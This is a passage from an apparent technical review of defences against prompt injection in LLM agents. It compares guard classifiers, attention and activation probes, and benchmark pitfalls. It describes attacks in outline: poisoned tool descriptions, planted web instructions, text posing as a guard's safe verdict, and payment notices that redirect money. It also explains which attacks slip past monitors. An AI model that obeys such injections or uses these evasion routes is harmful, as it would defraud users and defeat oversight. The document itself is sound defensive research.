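with λ = 2. If the guard gets 70% of safe and 90% of unsafe examples right, g is −0.2, so safe examples count 1.4 times as much and unsafe ones count as before. (The full version also caps the weights and allows a target other than equal accuracy.) Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed from 85.3% to 90.7%, while attack success went from 0.9% to 1.2%. Without a guard, the attacks succeeded 25.1% of the time. On AgentDyn the guard cut attack success from 21.2% to 9.3%, and harmless tasks completed fell from 73.3% to 66.7%.

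The best evidence that StepGuard learned to detect unsafe sessions from the generated labels comes from a test on 100 sessions from a separate NVIDIA dataset. People inspected each session, and StepGuard judged 82 correctly. It caught 44 of the 50 unsafe sessions and wrongly flagged 12 of the 50 safe ones, half of which contained an attack that did no harm. This is far better than guessing, but a false-positive rate of 24% would be hard to tolerate.

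For 15 sensitive tools, including payment services, StepGen pairs each unsafe call with a safe call whose arguments come from the user. A guard trained on these pairs could learn to flag account numbers taken from files, which would catch variant B but also flag legitimate bills. Harmless uses of sensitive tools did make up 43.6% of StepGuard's false positives on recorded sessions. The AgentDojo results suggest that such false positives seldom stop a task, at least on that benchmark.

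### Labels added to recorded sessions

TS-Guard is a useful comparison because its training sessions were recorded first and labelled afterwards. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) recorded agents attempting tasks from existing safety datasets, then annotated each proposed call as safe, controversial or unsafe under written guidelines. They also labelled whether the user's request was harmful and whether the call was linked to an injection. In training, the guard loses a third of its reward for each of the three labels it gets wrong. When it flags a call, the software passes its feedback to the agent and lets the agent reconsider. In Mou and colleagues' tests, this feedback cut harmful calls by 65% on average, and agents under injection attack completed about 10% more of their users' tasks.

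TS-Guard was trained on 2,193 steps from two datasets. On sessions from AgentDojo, which was not one of those datasets, it judged 91.7% of calls correctly, compared with 95.7% for StepGuard. On the 100 NVIDIA sessions, its accuracy was only 56%. Zheng and colleagues, who built StepGuard, ran that comparison, and TS-Guard was trained to judge single calls, not whole sessions. Even so, the gap suggests that the range of situations in the training data matters at least as much as careful labeling.

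### Pages with an instruction inserted

For agents that browse the web, labelling can be simpler still. In *WebAgentGuard*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 20 web pages with varied designs on each of 164 topics, and verified that five random pages per topic were harmless. They then inserted an instruction at a random position in each page. The original page gets the label "negative" and the altered one "positive", so nobody has to judge either. GPT-5 also wrote the reasoning for each label, and a filter removed examples whose reasoning gave the label away or reached the wrong one.

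The instructions came from Alpaca, a public collection used to train chatbots, so "positive" means a page contains an instruction that doesn't belong there, whether or not following it would harm anyone. The larger version of the guard detected 98.4% of pages altered this way and between 88% and 94% of attacks in three outside tests.

The guard's problem is false alarms on harmless pages. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from much of the same team, ran the guard beside an agent on WebArena, a benchmark of ordinary web tasks. The larger version flagged 13.1% of harmless steps. A likely reason is that the training pages contained inserted text only when the label was "positive". Real tutorials and support pages are full of instructions, and this training does little to teach the guard to let them through.

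### Training the guard against an attacker

WARD's own guard starts from a remedy for this. Its training has three stages.

1. **Ordinary detection.** An agent browses 709 real websites and ten imitation platforms, such as email and shopping sites, and the system saves what it sees. For a given spot on a page, Gemini 3 Flash writes one text that pursues an attacker's goal and another that fits the page and pursues none. The system inserts each into its own copy and labels the copies accordingly. This gives 177,585 examples, about half of them harmless.
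2. **Text aimed at the guard.** The guard reads the same page as the agent, so an attacker can address it directly. The system takes 10,500 malicious examples and adds text that poses as a finding that the page is safe. The label stays "malicious". Another 10,500 harmless examples keep the guard from flagging everything.
3. **Attacker and guard in turn.** Gemini 3 Flash writes new attacks against the current guard, the guard trains on the ones that fooled it, and the cycle repeats.

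In the third stage, the attacker has up to five tries per example. It sees its earlier attempts, how the guard classified them, and which attacks worked elsewhere on the same site. A validator rejects any text that is too weak to redirect an agent or misses the attacker's goal. The guard then receives a reward of 1 for the right label and location of the attack (page code, screenshot or both), 0.5 for the right label alone, and 0 otherwise. The stage runs for three rounds, with harmless examples mixed in.

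The labels in this stage depend on the validator's judgment, because the text is never tested on an agent. Gemini 3 Flash is both the attacker and the validator. Some "successful attacks" may therefore be texts that no agent would follow, and training on these would make the guard more likely to flag harmless pages. This doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale, since the finished guards flagged between 0.2% and 0.35% of harmless steps on WebArena.

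Cao and colleagues also measured what each stage contributes. After the first stage, the smaller guard caught at least 98.7% of attacks on each of five test sets, but only 62% when the attacker added text aimed at the guard to the page code. After the second stage, it caught all of these attacks, even though the added text in the test imitated the guard's own output format and the training examples did not. The third stage barely changed these figures. It mainly helped against an attacker who keeps retrying, reducing the share of cases in which the attacker succeeded within ten tries from 28.8% to 5.6%.

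The guard may have scored perfectly after the second stage because only malicious examples received text addressed to a guard, so it can treat any such text as proof of an attack. That rule is sensible for most of the web, but it could wrongly flag pages about security, which made up most of what Google found when it searched a web archive for injection patterns.

Varied training data in the first stage also helps. A guard trained only on the imitation platforms caught 81% of pop-up attacks, and one trained only on real sites caught 76% of attacks in a benchmark that includes emails and messages. A guard trained on both kinds of data caught nearly all the attacks in both tests. This fits Liu's finding that a classifier works on inputs whose form resembles its training data.

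### Attacks of a kind the guard has not seen

A defender can't generate every attack in advance, so the value of these guards depends on how well they detect attacks they weren't trained on. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tests this more directly than most papers. Its benchmark has 215 scenarios in which an agent works with business services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, and the user's request leaves some details unspecified. Some attacks plant a link that the agent repeats in its answer, while others change the content or the recipient of a message the agent was going to write. A language model writes a new attack for each run. Without a guard, the attacks succeeded in 32% of scenarios against the most resistant of eight models and 81% against the least resistant.

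The guard, AgentRedGuard, is a small classifier that reads each tool output before the agent does. An output is automatically labeled an attack if it contains the planted text and is longer than 120 characters, and harmless otherwise. The length rule is needed because a planted attack doesn't appear in every output. Without this rule, between a quarter and a half of the "attacks" would have been bare confirmations and error messages, and the classifier would have learned to flag those. The training set has 660 attacks, written by two Claude models, and 3,070 harmless outputs.

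For each of the three kinds of attack, Dingeto and Leeney then trained a version of the guard on the other two and tested it on the one left out.

| Left out of training | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Four of the 24 services | 132 of 133 (99.2%) |
| Attacks that change a message's content | 156 of 176 (88.6%) |
| Attacks that plant a link | 127 of 146 (87.0%) |
| Attacks that change the recipient | 276 of 338 (81.7%) |
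| Attacks written by Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% of 90 |
| Attacks written by GPT-5.4-mini | 85.5% of 269 |

The main version raised no false alarms on 110 harmless outputs. The weakest result is for attacks that change the recipient, which are the most similar to variant B. When the training data included these attacks, the guard caught 75 of 76.

StepGuard shows a similar pattern. A version that Zheng and colleagues trained on only two sources of risk correctly judged 74.9% of sessions involving six other sources. A version trained on all eight sources judged 76.8% correctly, and the untrained model judged 49.6% correctly.

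### The generator's habits

A guard trained on generated attacks may learn the generator's writing style. Much of the evidence that AgentRedGuard has this problem comes from its developers, Dingeto and Leeney, who chose a small classifier because the attacks share surface features, such as references to audit logs, web domains that sound like compliance departments, and official-looking footers. The same two models wrote every kind of attack in the training data, so leaving out one kind removes an aim but keeps the phrasing. The 82% to 89% result shows that the guard can do without examples of a particular aim, but it is much weaker evidence that the guard would catch an attacker who writes differently.

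The tests with other attacker models come closer to answering the objection. In those tests, the guard missed 10% to 15% of attacks. The real rate may be higher, because the new attackers worked from a sample of the same 215 scenarios, and each scenario specifies the exact link, phrase or address that must appear for the attack to succeed. Their texts probably share many of these strings with the training data.

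A classifier can also learn accidental patterns in how its dataset was put together. When Dingeto and Leeney gave their guard the user's request along with the tool output, it caught every attack and raised no false alarms. They then swapped the requests between the harmless and attack scenarios. The guard flagged 80% of harmless outputs paired with requests from the attack scenarios and caught only 60% of attacks paired with requests from the harmless scenarios. It had learned which set each request came from. After they corrected the data, the guard ignored the request.

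The best answer to the objection is to have the generator write the harmless examples too. In WARD the same model writes the malicious and harmless texts for the same kind of spot on the same page, and in StepGen the same model writes a safe and an unsafe continuation of the same session, so neither guard can succeed by recognising the author. WARD's results support this, since it caught practically every attack on four outside benchmarks, three of them based on attacks other researchers designed, while rarely flagging ordinary pages. AgentRedGuard's harmless examples are mostly ordinary records, empty lists and error messages. Real companies also send notices about audits and changed procedures, but its 110 harmless test outputs may have included few or none. The objection therefore casts serious doubt on AgentRedGuard's figures and much less on WARD's, although guards trained on one collection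 often do worse on another.

Matched examples can't help with an attack that has no distinguishing content. In one of WARD's failures, the user wanted the first ten used city bikes in Berlin under 200 euros, and the attacker added to the page a search box that already showed ten invented listings. The guard passed the box, which contained no instruction and looked like something the site might offer. Cao and colleagues note that a stricter guard would also flag many helpful page elements. Variant B has the same problem, because a thief's notice can match a genuine one in everything but the account number.

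## Reading the agent's internal signals

A defender who runs the agent's model, instead of renting access to it, can inspect the numbers the model computes while processing text. These numbers can show how a piece of text affects the model, whereas a separate classifier can only estimate that effect from the wording. Most take little extra computation to obtain, because the model produces them anyway.

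A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called the token's hidden activation, which reflects the token and the text before it. A guard can read these activations directly or compare them before and after a tool output arrives. It can also read the model's attention. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head assigns every earlier token a weight that determines how much the model draws on it. If the heads weight one tool's description heavily while the model writes a payment request, that description probably influenced the request.

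One attention score needs no labelled data, and another needs 30 short sentences with and without a simple attack. Detectors that read activations usually learn from thousands of automatically labelled examples. Skynet fits its score to traces of harmless sessions alone. None of the methods in this section does that, but harmless sessions are enough to set their alarm thresholds.

### Tracing a call to a poisoned description

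*MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to detect calls caused by a poisoned tool description and to identify that description. In Shi and colleagues' banking example, the poisoned description belongs to a backup tool that the agent never calls, so that description should have little influence on the email the agent sends. *MindGuard* raises an alarm if the influence is strong.

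When the agent proposes a tool call, MindGuard divides the context into the user's request, each tool's description and any earlier tool outputs. It measures how much attention each part receives while the model writes the tool's name, and again while it writes the arguments. Some tokens attract heavy attention regardless of what the text means, so MindGuard removes tokens that receive a lot of attention spread evenly across the output. It also sums the squares of the attention weights instead of the weights themselves, so that many tiny weights don't give a long description a high total. For example, a hundred weights of 0.01 sum to 1, but their squares sum to 0.01, while a single weight of 0.5 contributes 0.25 when squared.

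Call this sum w. For each tool s that the agent is not calling, MindGuard computes

α(s) = w(s) / [w(user's request) + w(called tool's description)]

and raises an alarm if α(s) exceeds a threshold τ for either the name or the arguments. The tool with the high score is the suspected source. The separate check on arguments is for descriptions that leave the choice of tool alone and change, for example, only the recipient of an email.

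Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard on MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions. With Qwen3-8B as the agent and τ = 0.9, it caught 62 of 68 poisoned calls (91.2%). It flagged 0.9% of harmless calls when a poisoned description was in the context, and none when the context was clean. Across seven model set-ups, it identified the right tool in at least 95.5% of the attacks it caught. The check added less than a second.

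MindGuard needs no training. Wang and colleagues used the same noise filter for every model and needed labels only to measure the results. They report error rates at fixed thresholds only for Qwen3-8B, so a defender using another model would have to choose the threshold τ. A set of harmless calls is enough to do this.

The alarm rule covers only the descriptions of tools that the agent isn't calling. It would miss a poisoned description of the tool the agent does call, because that description counts as a legitimate influence. It would also miss both bill attacks, where the planted text is in a file. Extending the rule to files wouldn't solve this, because the account number on a genuine bill also comes from a file.

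*RouteGuard* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines attention with activations to screen skill files, which are reusable instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Poisoned text is hard to spot in these files because benign ones are also full of instructions. RouteGuard needs labelled skill files because it weights its two scores by how well each performed on validation examples.

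Its headline F1 score, for attacks hidden in a skill's description, is 0.8834. But the precision (0.9334) and true-positive rate (0.6442) reported for the same test give an F1 of about 0.76. Averaging over several runs can't explain the difference, because it could only lower the reported F1. The attention score alone also reached 0.76, so this test doesn't show that adding activations helps.

### Attention to the user's task

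Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, measure how much attention a model gives its original instruction just before it starts to answer. They found that during an attack some heads shift their attention from that instruction to the injected one. To find these heads, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences, then made a second version of each with a simple attack at the end. They keep a head if

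μ₀ − 4σ₀ > μ₁ + 4σ₁,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of its attention to the instruction on the plain sentences, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same for the attacked ones. The average over the selected heads is the focus score, and a low score raises an alarm.

Hung and colleagues call Attention Tracker training-free and report that the same heads work across datasets. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out that the generated sentences are a training set, and they found that the selected heads don't carry over well to agents. Averaged over five small models, Attention Tracker's AUROC was 0.97 on a collection of short prompts but 0.57 on AgentDojo, which is close to chance. AgentDojo's tool outputs are long and structured, and in the model that Kawasaki and Lee plotted, the focus scores of harmless and attacked outputs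 largely overlapped. In another model, attention to the user's task rose under attack in 42% of heads, and Attention Tracker's selection rule discards all of those heads.

Kawasaki and Lee built a version that uses every attention head and gives more weight to those that separate attacks from harmless text well. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 on AgentDojo when trained on other AgentDojo samples, but only 0.62 to 0.65 when trained on other data. These figures are rough because the study had only 51 AgentDojo samples, but the gap is large enough to suggest that attention contains a usable signal in agent sessions and that finding it requires labelled examples from similar sessions.

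A tool output can also contain instructions that help with the task. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grammar checker that tells a writing agent to simplify long sentences. Its classifier uses the attention between the tool output and the user's request to distinguish instructions that conflict with the task, instructions that support it, and outputs with no instructions. The classifier needs labelled examples of all three, which GPT-4o generated.

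### Probes that read activations

A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. If h is an activation, the probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where w is a list of weights, b is a single number and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the language model unchanged.

*Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) describes TaskTracker, a system that uses linear probes. It records the model's activation at the last token twice, first when the model has read only the user's request and again when it has also read the outside text. The probe receives the difference between the two activations. Both times, TaskTracker prompts the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, which is meant to make the activations reflect the instructions in the context.

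TaskTracker's probes were trained on question-answering data rather than examples from agents' work. A program paired questions with Wikipedia paragraphs and inserted an extra instruction into some of them, so every example could be labeled automatically. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on six models, even though the test included jailbreaks and malicious instructions, which were absent from the training data. On a harder private collection with long documents, synthetic emails and tool use, the AUROC was 0.934, and it rose to 0.989 after retraining on similar data. The probes therefore transferred well beyond their original training data, but TaskTracker's main tests involved one request and one document, not a session with many tool calls.

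### Probes that learn the conversation

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) show that the usual test for probes in longer sessions can give a high score to a detector that uses no data from the model. They collected about 23,000 AgentDojo sessions for each of six open models. In the usual test, the attack examples are moments when an agent has just read an injection, and the harmless examples are other moments in the same attacked sessions. But injections in AgentDojo arrive at predictable steps and make tool outputs longer, so the two groups also differ in timing and output length.

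Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on only seven numbers, four for position in the conversation and three for text length. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications that appeared in its training data and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. Probes that read the agent's internal signals scored 0.97 to 1.00, so the usual test barely distinguishes them from a classifier that uses only position and length.

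Kale and Vishwanath then made fairer comparisons, using "clean twins" and "look-alikes" of the attacks. If the attack is a bill with an injection, its clean twin is the same step of the same task with an ordinary bill. A look-alike has a harmless notice, such as a change of meeting time, in the same format as the injection. They added both kinds to the training data as harmless examples, and also added attacks stripped of their special formatting.

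The table gives median percentages across the six models. The last column uses a strict threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, and the other columns use the default threshold of 0.5. "Successful attacks" are those that fooled the agent.

| Applications | Probe | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Unformatted attacks caught | Successful attacks caught |
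|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Standard | 80 | 98 | 98 | 79 |
| Seen in training | Better classifier, same data | 59 | 95 | 97 | 91 |
| Seen in training | Better classifier, matched examples | 17 | 11 | 96 | 95 |
| New | Standard | 70 | 94 | 95 | 80 |
| New | Better classifier, same data | 39 | 81 | 89 | 69 |
| New | Better classifier, matched examples | 6 | 10 | 58 | 82 |

In seen applications, changing only the training data cut false alarms on injection-free conversations from 41–80% to 4–27%, depending on the model. On look-alikes, it cut them from 92–98% to 3–16%. The timing of the added examples matters. In a separate comparison, adding clean twins reduced false alarms on other twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of harmless moments from other points in the sessions reduced them only to 45%. A defender can get the twins by running the same tasks without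 attacks, so nobody has to label them by hand.

The improvement in detection is smaller. At the strict threshold, the better classifier caught a median 91% of successful attacks without the matched examples and 95% with them. Most clean twins score below that threshold anyway, but the matched examples cut the share of look-alikes that the same classifier flagged from 44% to 2%.

It is also unclear how much the activations add in familiar applications. Kale and Vishwanath used the same matched examples to train a simple text classifier on word counts from the latest tool output. It caught a median 100% of successful attacks at the strict threshold and raised fewer false alarms than the probe at the default threshold. AgentDojo reuses its attack templates and attackers' account numbers, which probably favours a classifier that counts words. The probe was better at catching attacks without special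 formatting (96% against 85%), which matters because real attackers have no reason to use AgentDojo's format.

### What fails in new applications

To test performance on new applications, Kale and Vishwanath trained on two of AgentDojo's four applications and tested on the other two. The improved probe still raised few false alarms, but its scores were lower overall, so it could miss attacks that would have exceeded the threshold in a familiar application. At the default threshold, it caught 58% of unformatted attacks, down from 96%.

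Detection also depended heavily on the model. With the strict threshold from the training applications, the probe caught 94% of successful attacks on Qwen3-8B but 69% on Gemma-4-31B. Training on three applications instead of two made little difference.

A defender could reset the threshold using harmless traffic from the new application. Doing so lowered the improved probe's median detection rate from 82% to 74%, but raised the standard probe's from 80% to 87% at a similar false-alarm rate. So matched examples don't guarantee a better detector in a new application. The text classifier depended even more on the threshold, catching 38% of successful attacks with the old one and 87% with a new one.

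For four of the six models, the agent fell for far fewer of the attacks the improved probe missed than of those it caught, so some of the misses would have done no harm.

### Presence of an injection or obedience to it

An injection can be in the context without changing what the agent does. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested whether internal signals track the presence of an injection or the agent's obedience to it. They compared five signals on two open models, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts for each model. Language-model judges decided whether each response had obeyed the attack. By their count, Qwen3.6-35B obeyed 800 times and Gemma-4-26B obeyed 569 times.

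- **PIShield** is a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt, trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones.
- **J-Lens** translates activations into words the model might be about to use, and a probe checks for concepts related to attacks.
- **Attention Tracker** measures the loss of attention to the user's task.
- **Role Confusion** measures how closely the model's representation of outside text resembles that of a system message, which has more authority.
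- **The exposure probe** reads the activation just before the response and learns from whether an agent has just read an injection.

The table shows each signal's AUROC for separating obeyed or ignored attacks from the same harmless prompts.

| Signal | Qwen: obeyed | Qwen: ignored | Gemma: obeyed | Gemma: ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
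| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-Lens are better at detecting attacks the model ignored than attacks it obeyed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection leaves a strong trace in the activations and is also easy for the model to reject. The other three signals are better at detecting attacks the model obeyed, and Attention Tracker shows the largest difference. A model has to draw on an injected instruction to obey it, and attention measures this fairly directly.

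The obeyed and ignored attacks also differed in wording and type, which could explain part of the pattern. For Gemma, 234 of the 569 obeyed attacks came from one recipe, which added a claim of authority to attacks that had failed. A signal that responds to that recipe would seem to track obedience. But the recipe produced only 53 of Qwen's 800 obeyed attacks, and the pattern has the same direction on both models for all five signals, so the recipe probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

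Attention Tracker's good results here are consistent with its near-chance score on AgentDojo, because Gupta and Tembey used a fixed format that an agent's context rarely follows, with a short task before clearly marked outside text. Its AUROC was also lower when measured over all attacks, whether or not the model obeyed them, at 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma.

TaskTracker seems to detect the presence of an injected task, since Abdelnabi and colleagues found similar scores whether or not the model had carried it out. That suits a guard that screens tool outputs, because an ignored injection is still worth removing. A guard that blocks tool calls needs to detect whether the model obeyed the injection, or it will interrupt agents that have already ignored the attack. A probe can be trained to detect obedience directly. Gupta and Tembey cite a detector called BASIS, whose obedience probe separated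 obeyed from ignored attacks with a mean AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.707 for its probe for the presence of an injection. Training an obedience probe requires labels for what the model did, not just for where a program planted text.

Variant B of the bill attack would be hard to detect with either kind of signal, because the false notice need not contain an instruction and high attention to the bill file is normal. None of these studies tests such a notice.

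### Closed models

Providers of closed models don't give outside users access to activations or attention, so a company whose agent uses such a model through a paid API can't apply any of these methods to it. Wang and colleagues designed MindGuard mainly for providers, and Kale and Vishwanath note that Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. Customers of such a provider may benefit from its probes but can't retrain them on their own tools.

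The company could instead run an open model beside the agent, give it the same text and read its internal signals, much as CausalArmor uses a small open model to compute probabilities. These signals might reveal an injection, but they would be much weaker evidence of whether the agent's closed model is about to obey it, since two models can react differently to the same text.

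## Measuring a detector so that the result holds in use

A defender can build many detectors without labelled attacks but still needs them to test how well a detector works. Counting hits and misses takes sessions that contain known attacks, and counting false alarms takes sessions known to be harmless. Most researchers get both from benchmarks in which a program plants the attacks, which makes the labels easy to produce. Making the test resemble the agent's real work is harder, and several common choices in test design make a detector look much better than it will be in use.

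### Deciding what counts as an attack

When an agent reads an injection and ignores it, an alarm can count as a hit or as a false positive. Evaluators have to state which they chose, because the choice can change the result a lot.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) shows how the choice of harmless examples can raise a detector's AUROC without making it better at recognising a hijacked agent. One detector had an AUROC of 0.473, slightly worse than guessing, at separating obeyed attacks from ordinary sessions. Adding ignored attacks to the harmless side raised its AUROC to 0.626, because the detector happened to give those attacks low scores.

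### AgentDojo: checking what the agent changed

Many of the methods in earlier sections were tested on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four workplaces: an office with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each stores its data in ordinary program objects, such as an inbox, which the agent's tools read and change. Some of these objects contain placeholder text that an attack can replace.

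The first version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same workplace gives 629 attack cases. The bank, for example, has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 cases. One task is to pay the bill in a file, and one attacker goal is to send the attacker as much money as possible.

Each task comes with a short program that checks whether the agent succeeded by reading its answer and comparing the workplace before and after the session. Each attacker goal has a similar check. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge. The checks label each session by what the agent did, so no person has to read it.

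Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found faults in these checks in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. Some injections overwrite information the agent needs, including the items and amounts in a bill it is supposed to pay, so the agent fails the task even if it ignores the attack. One check requires a person's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the right message and an extra one fails. After the researchers corrected such cases, the share of tasks that an undefended GPT-4o completed under one attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. Older figures for utility under attack are therefore probably too low for both guarded and unguarded agents.

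AgentDojo also contains few attacks like variant B of the bill example, in which the agent makes the expected payment to the wrong account. The tools needed for the user's task are enough to carry out the attack in only 17% of cases. In the rest, the attacker needs another tool, which favors any detector that looks for unexpected tools. A defender worried about altered payments should report results on those 17% of cases separately.

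### AgentDrift: sessions labelled step by step

AgentDojo runs live agents, so researchers who want recorded sessions have to collect them. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) provides 12,536 ready-made sessions. Llama 3.3 70B generated all of their content, including the agent's thoughts, its tool calls and the tools' replies. The sessions cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical work, and use 103 tools, none of which is shared between areas.

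| Category | Sessions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 4,000 | The agent does the user's task |
| Attacked | 5,536 | The agent reads an injection and obeys it at least once |
| Failed attack | 1,500 | The agent reads an injection, refuses and finishes the task |
| Hard negative | 1,500 | Legitimate content looks like an attack |

In one hard negative, a user asks for a summary of an email thread. The thread mentions forwarding a document to an audit address, and the agent's summary mentions a $5,000 payment to a vendor. The audit address belongs to the user's own company, and the agent does only what the user asked.

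Every step is also labeled as benign, injection point, hijacked or failed injection. In 3,136 of the attacked sessions, the agent works for the attacker from the injection to the end. In 1,500 it obeys for one or two steps and then recovers, and in 900 it takes a single hijacked step some time after the injection, between normal steps. A simple classifier using six surface features, such as whether a call contains an outside email address, caught 88% of the full hijacks but only 8% of those in which the agent recovered.

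The labels come from the instructions for writing each session, which specified what kind of step belonged where. A program then rejected sessions with a broken format, a wrong pattern of labels or a tool from outside the area, and accepted 12,536 of 15,900. Pinjari and Saint-Germain checked 1,200 sessions by hand and found 99.6% labelled correctly.

They had also used the same Llama model to review the sessions, with much worse results. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, often because it classified legitimate requests as suspicious. A stronger model might do better, but a defender who uses a language model to label the test set should check a sample by hand, especially the harmless sessions that look like attacks.

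AgentDrift has its own shortcuts. Each session has an invented user with a name, a company and contacts, and in four of the five areas most of these users appear in only one category of session. Looking up the user in the training data correctly classified 86.1% of test sessions as attacked or not, compared with 55.8% for always guessing the more common answer. One invented web domain also appears in 28.9% of the injected outputs. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend hiding names and domains, or not using the same invented user in both the training and test data.

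### What eleven published evaluations left out

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' traces, including those of TraceAegis, Skynet, Trajectory Guard, Agent-Sentry and LlamaFirewall. Attacked or abnormal sessions made up between 16% and 86% of the test sets that mixed them with harmless ones. None of the evaluations varied that share. Six did not test the detector on a second benchmark or source of data, and the other five did so only partially. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed some work, but it covers most of the trace detectors in this report.

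To find out what such tests hide, Abbasi and colleagues ran several detectors on AgentDrift and on recorded AgentDojo sessions:

- **Behaviour only** uses ten features that don't name any tool, such as the number of calls and the length of the outputs.
- **Behaviour and tools** adds how often the agent called each tool.
- **Tool sequence** is a small neural network that reads the tools in order, along with the ten features.
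- **Words** counts words in the full text of the session, including the injection.
- **AlignmentCheck** is Meta's prompted judge, which Abbasi and colleagues ran with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and with a commercial one, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The first four detectors' scores show how an evaluation can mislead, but not how well a detector without labels would work, because those four learned from labelled attacks. The AlignmentCheck result directly tests a method that needs no labels from the defender. Abbasi and colleagues gave AlignmentCheck the tool names and arguments but none of the tools' outputs, so its input never included the injection.

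### Choosing harmless cases

The false-positive rate depends on which harmless sessions the evaluator includes. The detector using behaviour and tools flagged 11.8% of AgentDrift's benign sessions, 21.8% of its failed attacks and 38.7% of its hard negatives, and an evaluator could honestly report any of these as the false-positive rate.

An evaluation that leaves out ordinary work can hide the fact that a detector is useless. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, for example, first measured its memory detector's false positives only on sessions where an attacker had poisoned the memory but a defence had stopped the theft. A later test across 13 models included ordinary sessions and showed that the detector was flagging agents simply for checking their memory before sending a message.

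Hard cases written by the developer may not be enough either. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested injection classifiers on single prompts. One had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts taken from public collections. Adding hard harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples but left many on the public prompts. Shire and Kim chose the public prompts to provoke false alarms, so the one-third rate is not an estimate for everyday traffic. But the result is a good reason to take some of the hard cases from a different source than the training data.

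For a company's own agent, the company's records are probably the best source of harmless test cases. A bank's payment agent will process real notices about audits, overdue bills and new account details, and a test without them would miss the false alarms that matter most.

### Testing with tools the detector has not seen

Zavrak found that randomly dividing sessions into training and test data can inflate results, because both sets contain the same tasks. On AgentDrift, using different tasks for training and testing made little difference, since all the tasks in an area use the same tools, but testing on new tools made a large difference.

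Abbasi and colleagues measured this with tool coverage, the share of tool calls in the test data that use a tool from the training data. If 150 of 200 test calls use tools from the training data, coverage is 75%. They lowered coverage by hiding the names of randomly chosen tools and leaving the rest of the session unchanged.

With full coverage, the tool-sequence network scored best, with an AUROC of 0.936. The detector using behaviour and tools scored 0.879, and the one using only behaviour scored 0.830. With no familiar tools, the order reversed. The behaviour-only detector still scored 0.830, while the one using behaviour and tools fell to 0.787 and the sequence network fell to 0.674. Each lead disappeared between 78% and 48% coverage, so if half of an agent's calls go to new tools, it may need a different detector from the one that scored best in the test.

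This happens because neither detector was trained on sessions with unknown tools. The sequence network uses one placeholder for every unknown tool, and it never learned what to do with that placeholder. The detector that counts tools records zero for every known tool when a session contains only new ones, and its formula happens to push the scores of such sessions towards "attack".

Hiding some tool names during training largely fixes this. The sequence network then scored 0.943 with full coverage and 0.794 with none. The score with no coverage is still below that of behaviour only, but by much less than before. The reversal may not be general, because behaviour only did not consistently overtake behaviour and tools when Abbasi and colleagues held out one AgentDojo workplace at a time.

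### Fixing the threshold in advance

A guard in use needs a threshold before attacks arrive, so an evaluator shouldn't choose one by looking at the test results. Liu chose the threshold that way when comparing ready-made guards.

A defender without labelled attacks can set the threshold on harmless data. *PVDetector* (2026), which tests a detector for agents with a narrow purpose, takes 100 random harmless queries, picks a threshold that flags at most 1% of them, and measures the results on the remaining queries. The procedure is sound, but 100 queries is a small sample. If one of them exceeds the threshold, the true false-positive rate could easily be several percent. It takes about 300 independent harmless sessions with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

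Abbasi and colleagues instead chose thresholds that flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data. On new AgentDrift sessions with familiar tools, the detector using behaviour and tools still caught 77.1% of attacks, but the sequence network caught only 68.2%.

Thresholds can also depend on chance. Shire and Kim trained the same classifier five times from different random starting points and chose a threshold on validation data each time. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, so an old threshold may be useless after retraining.

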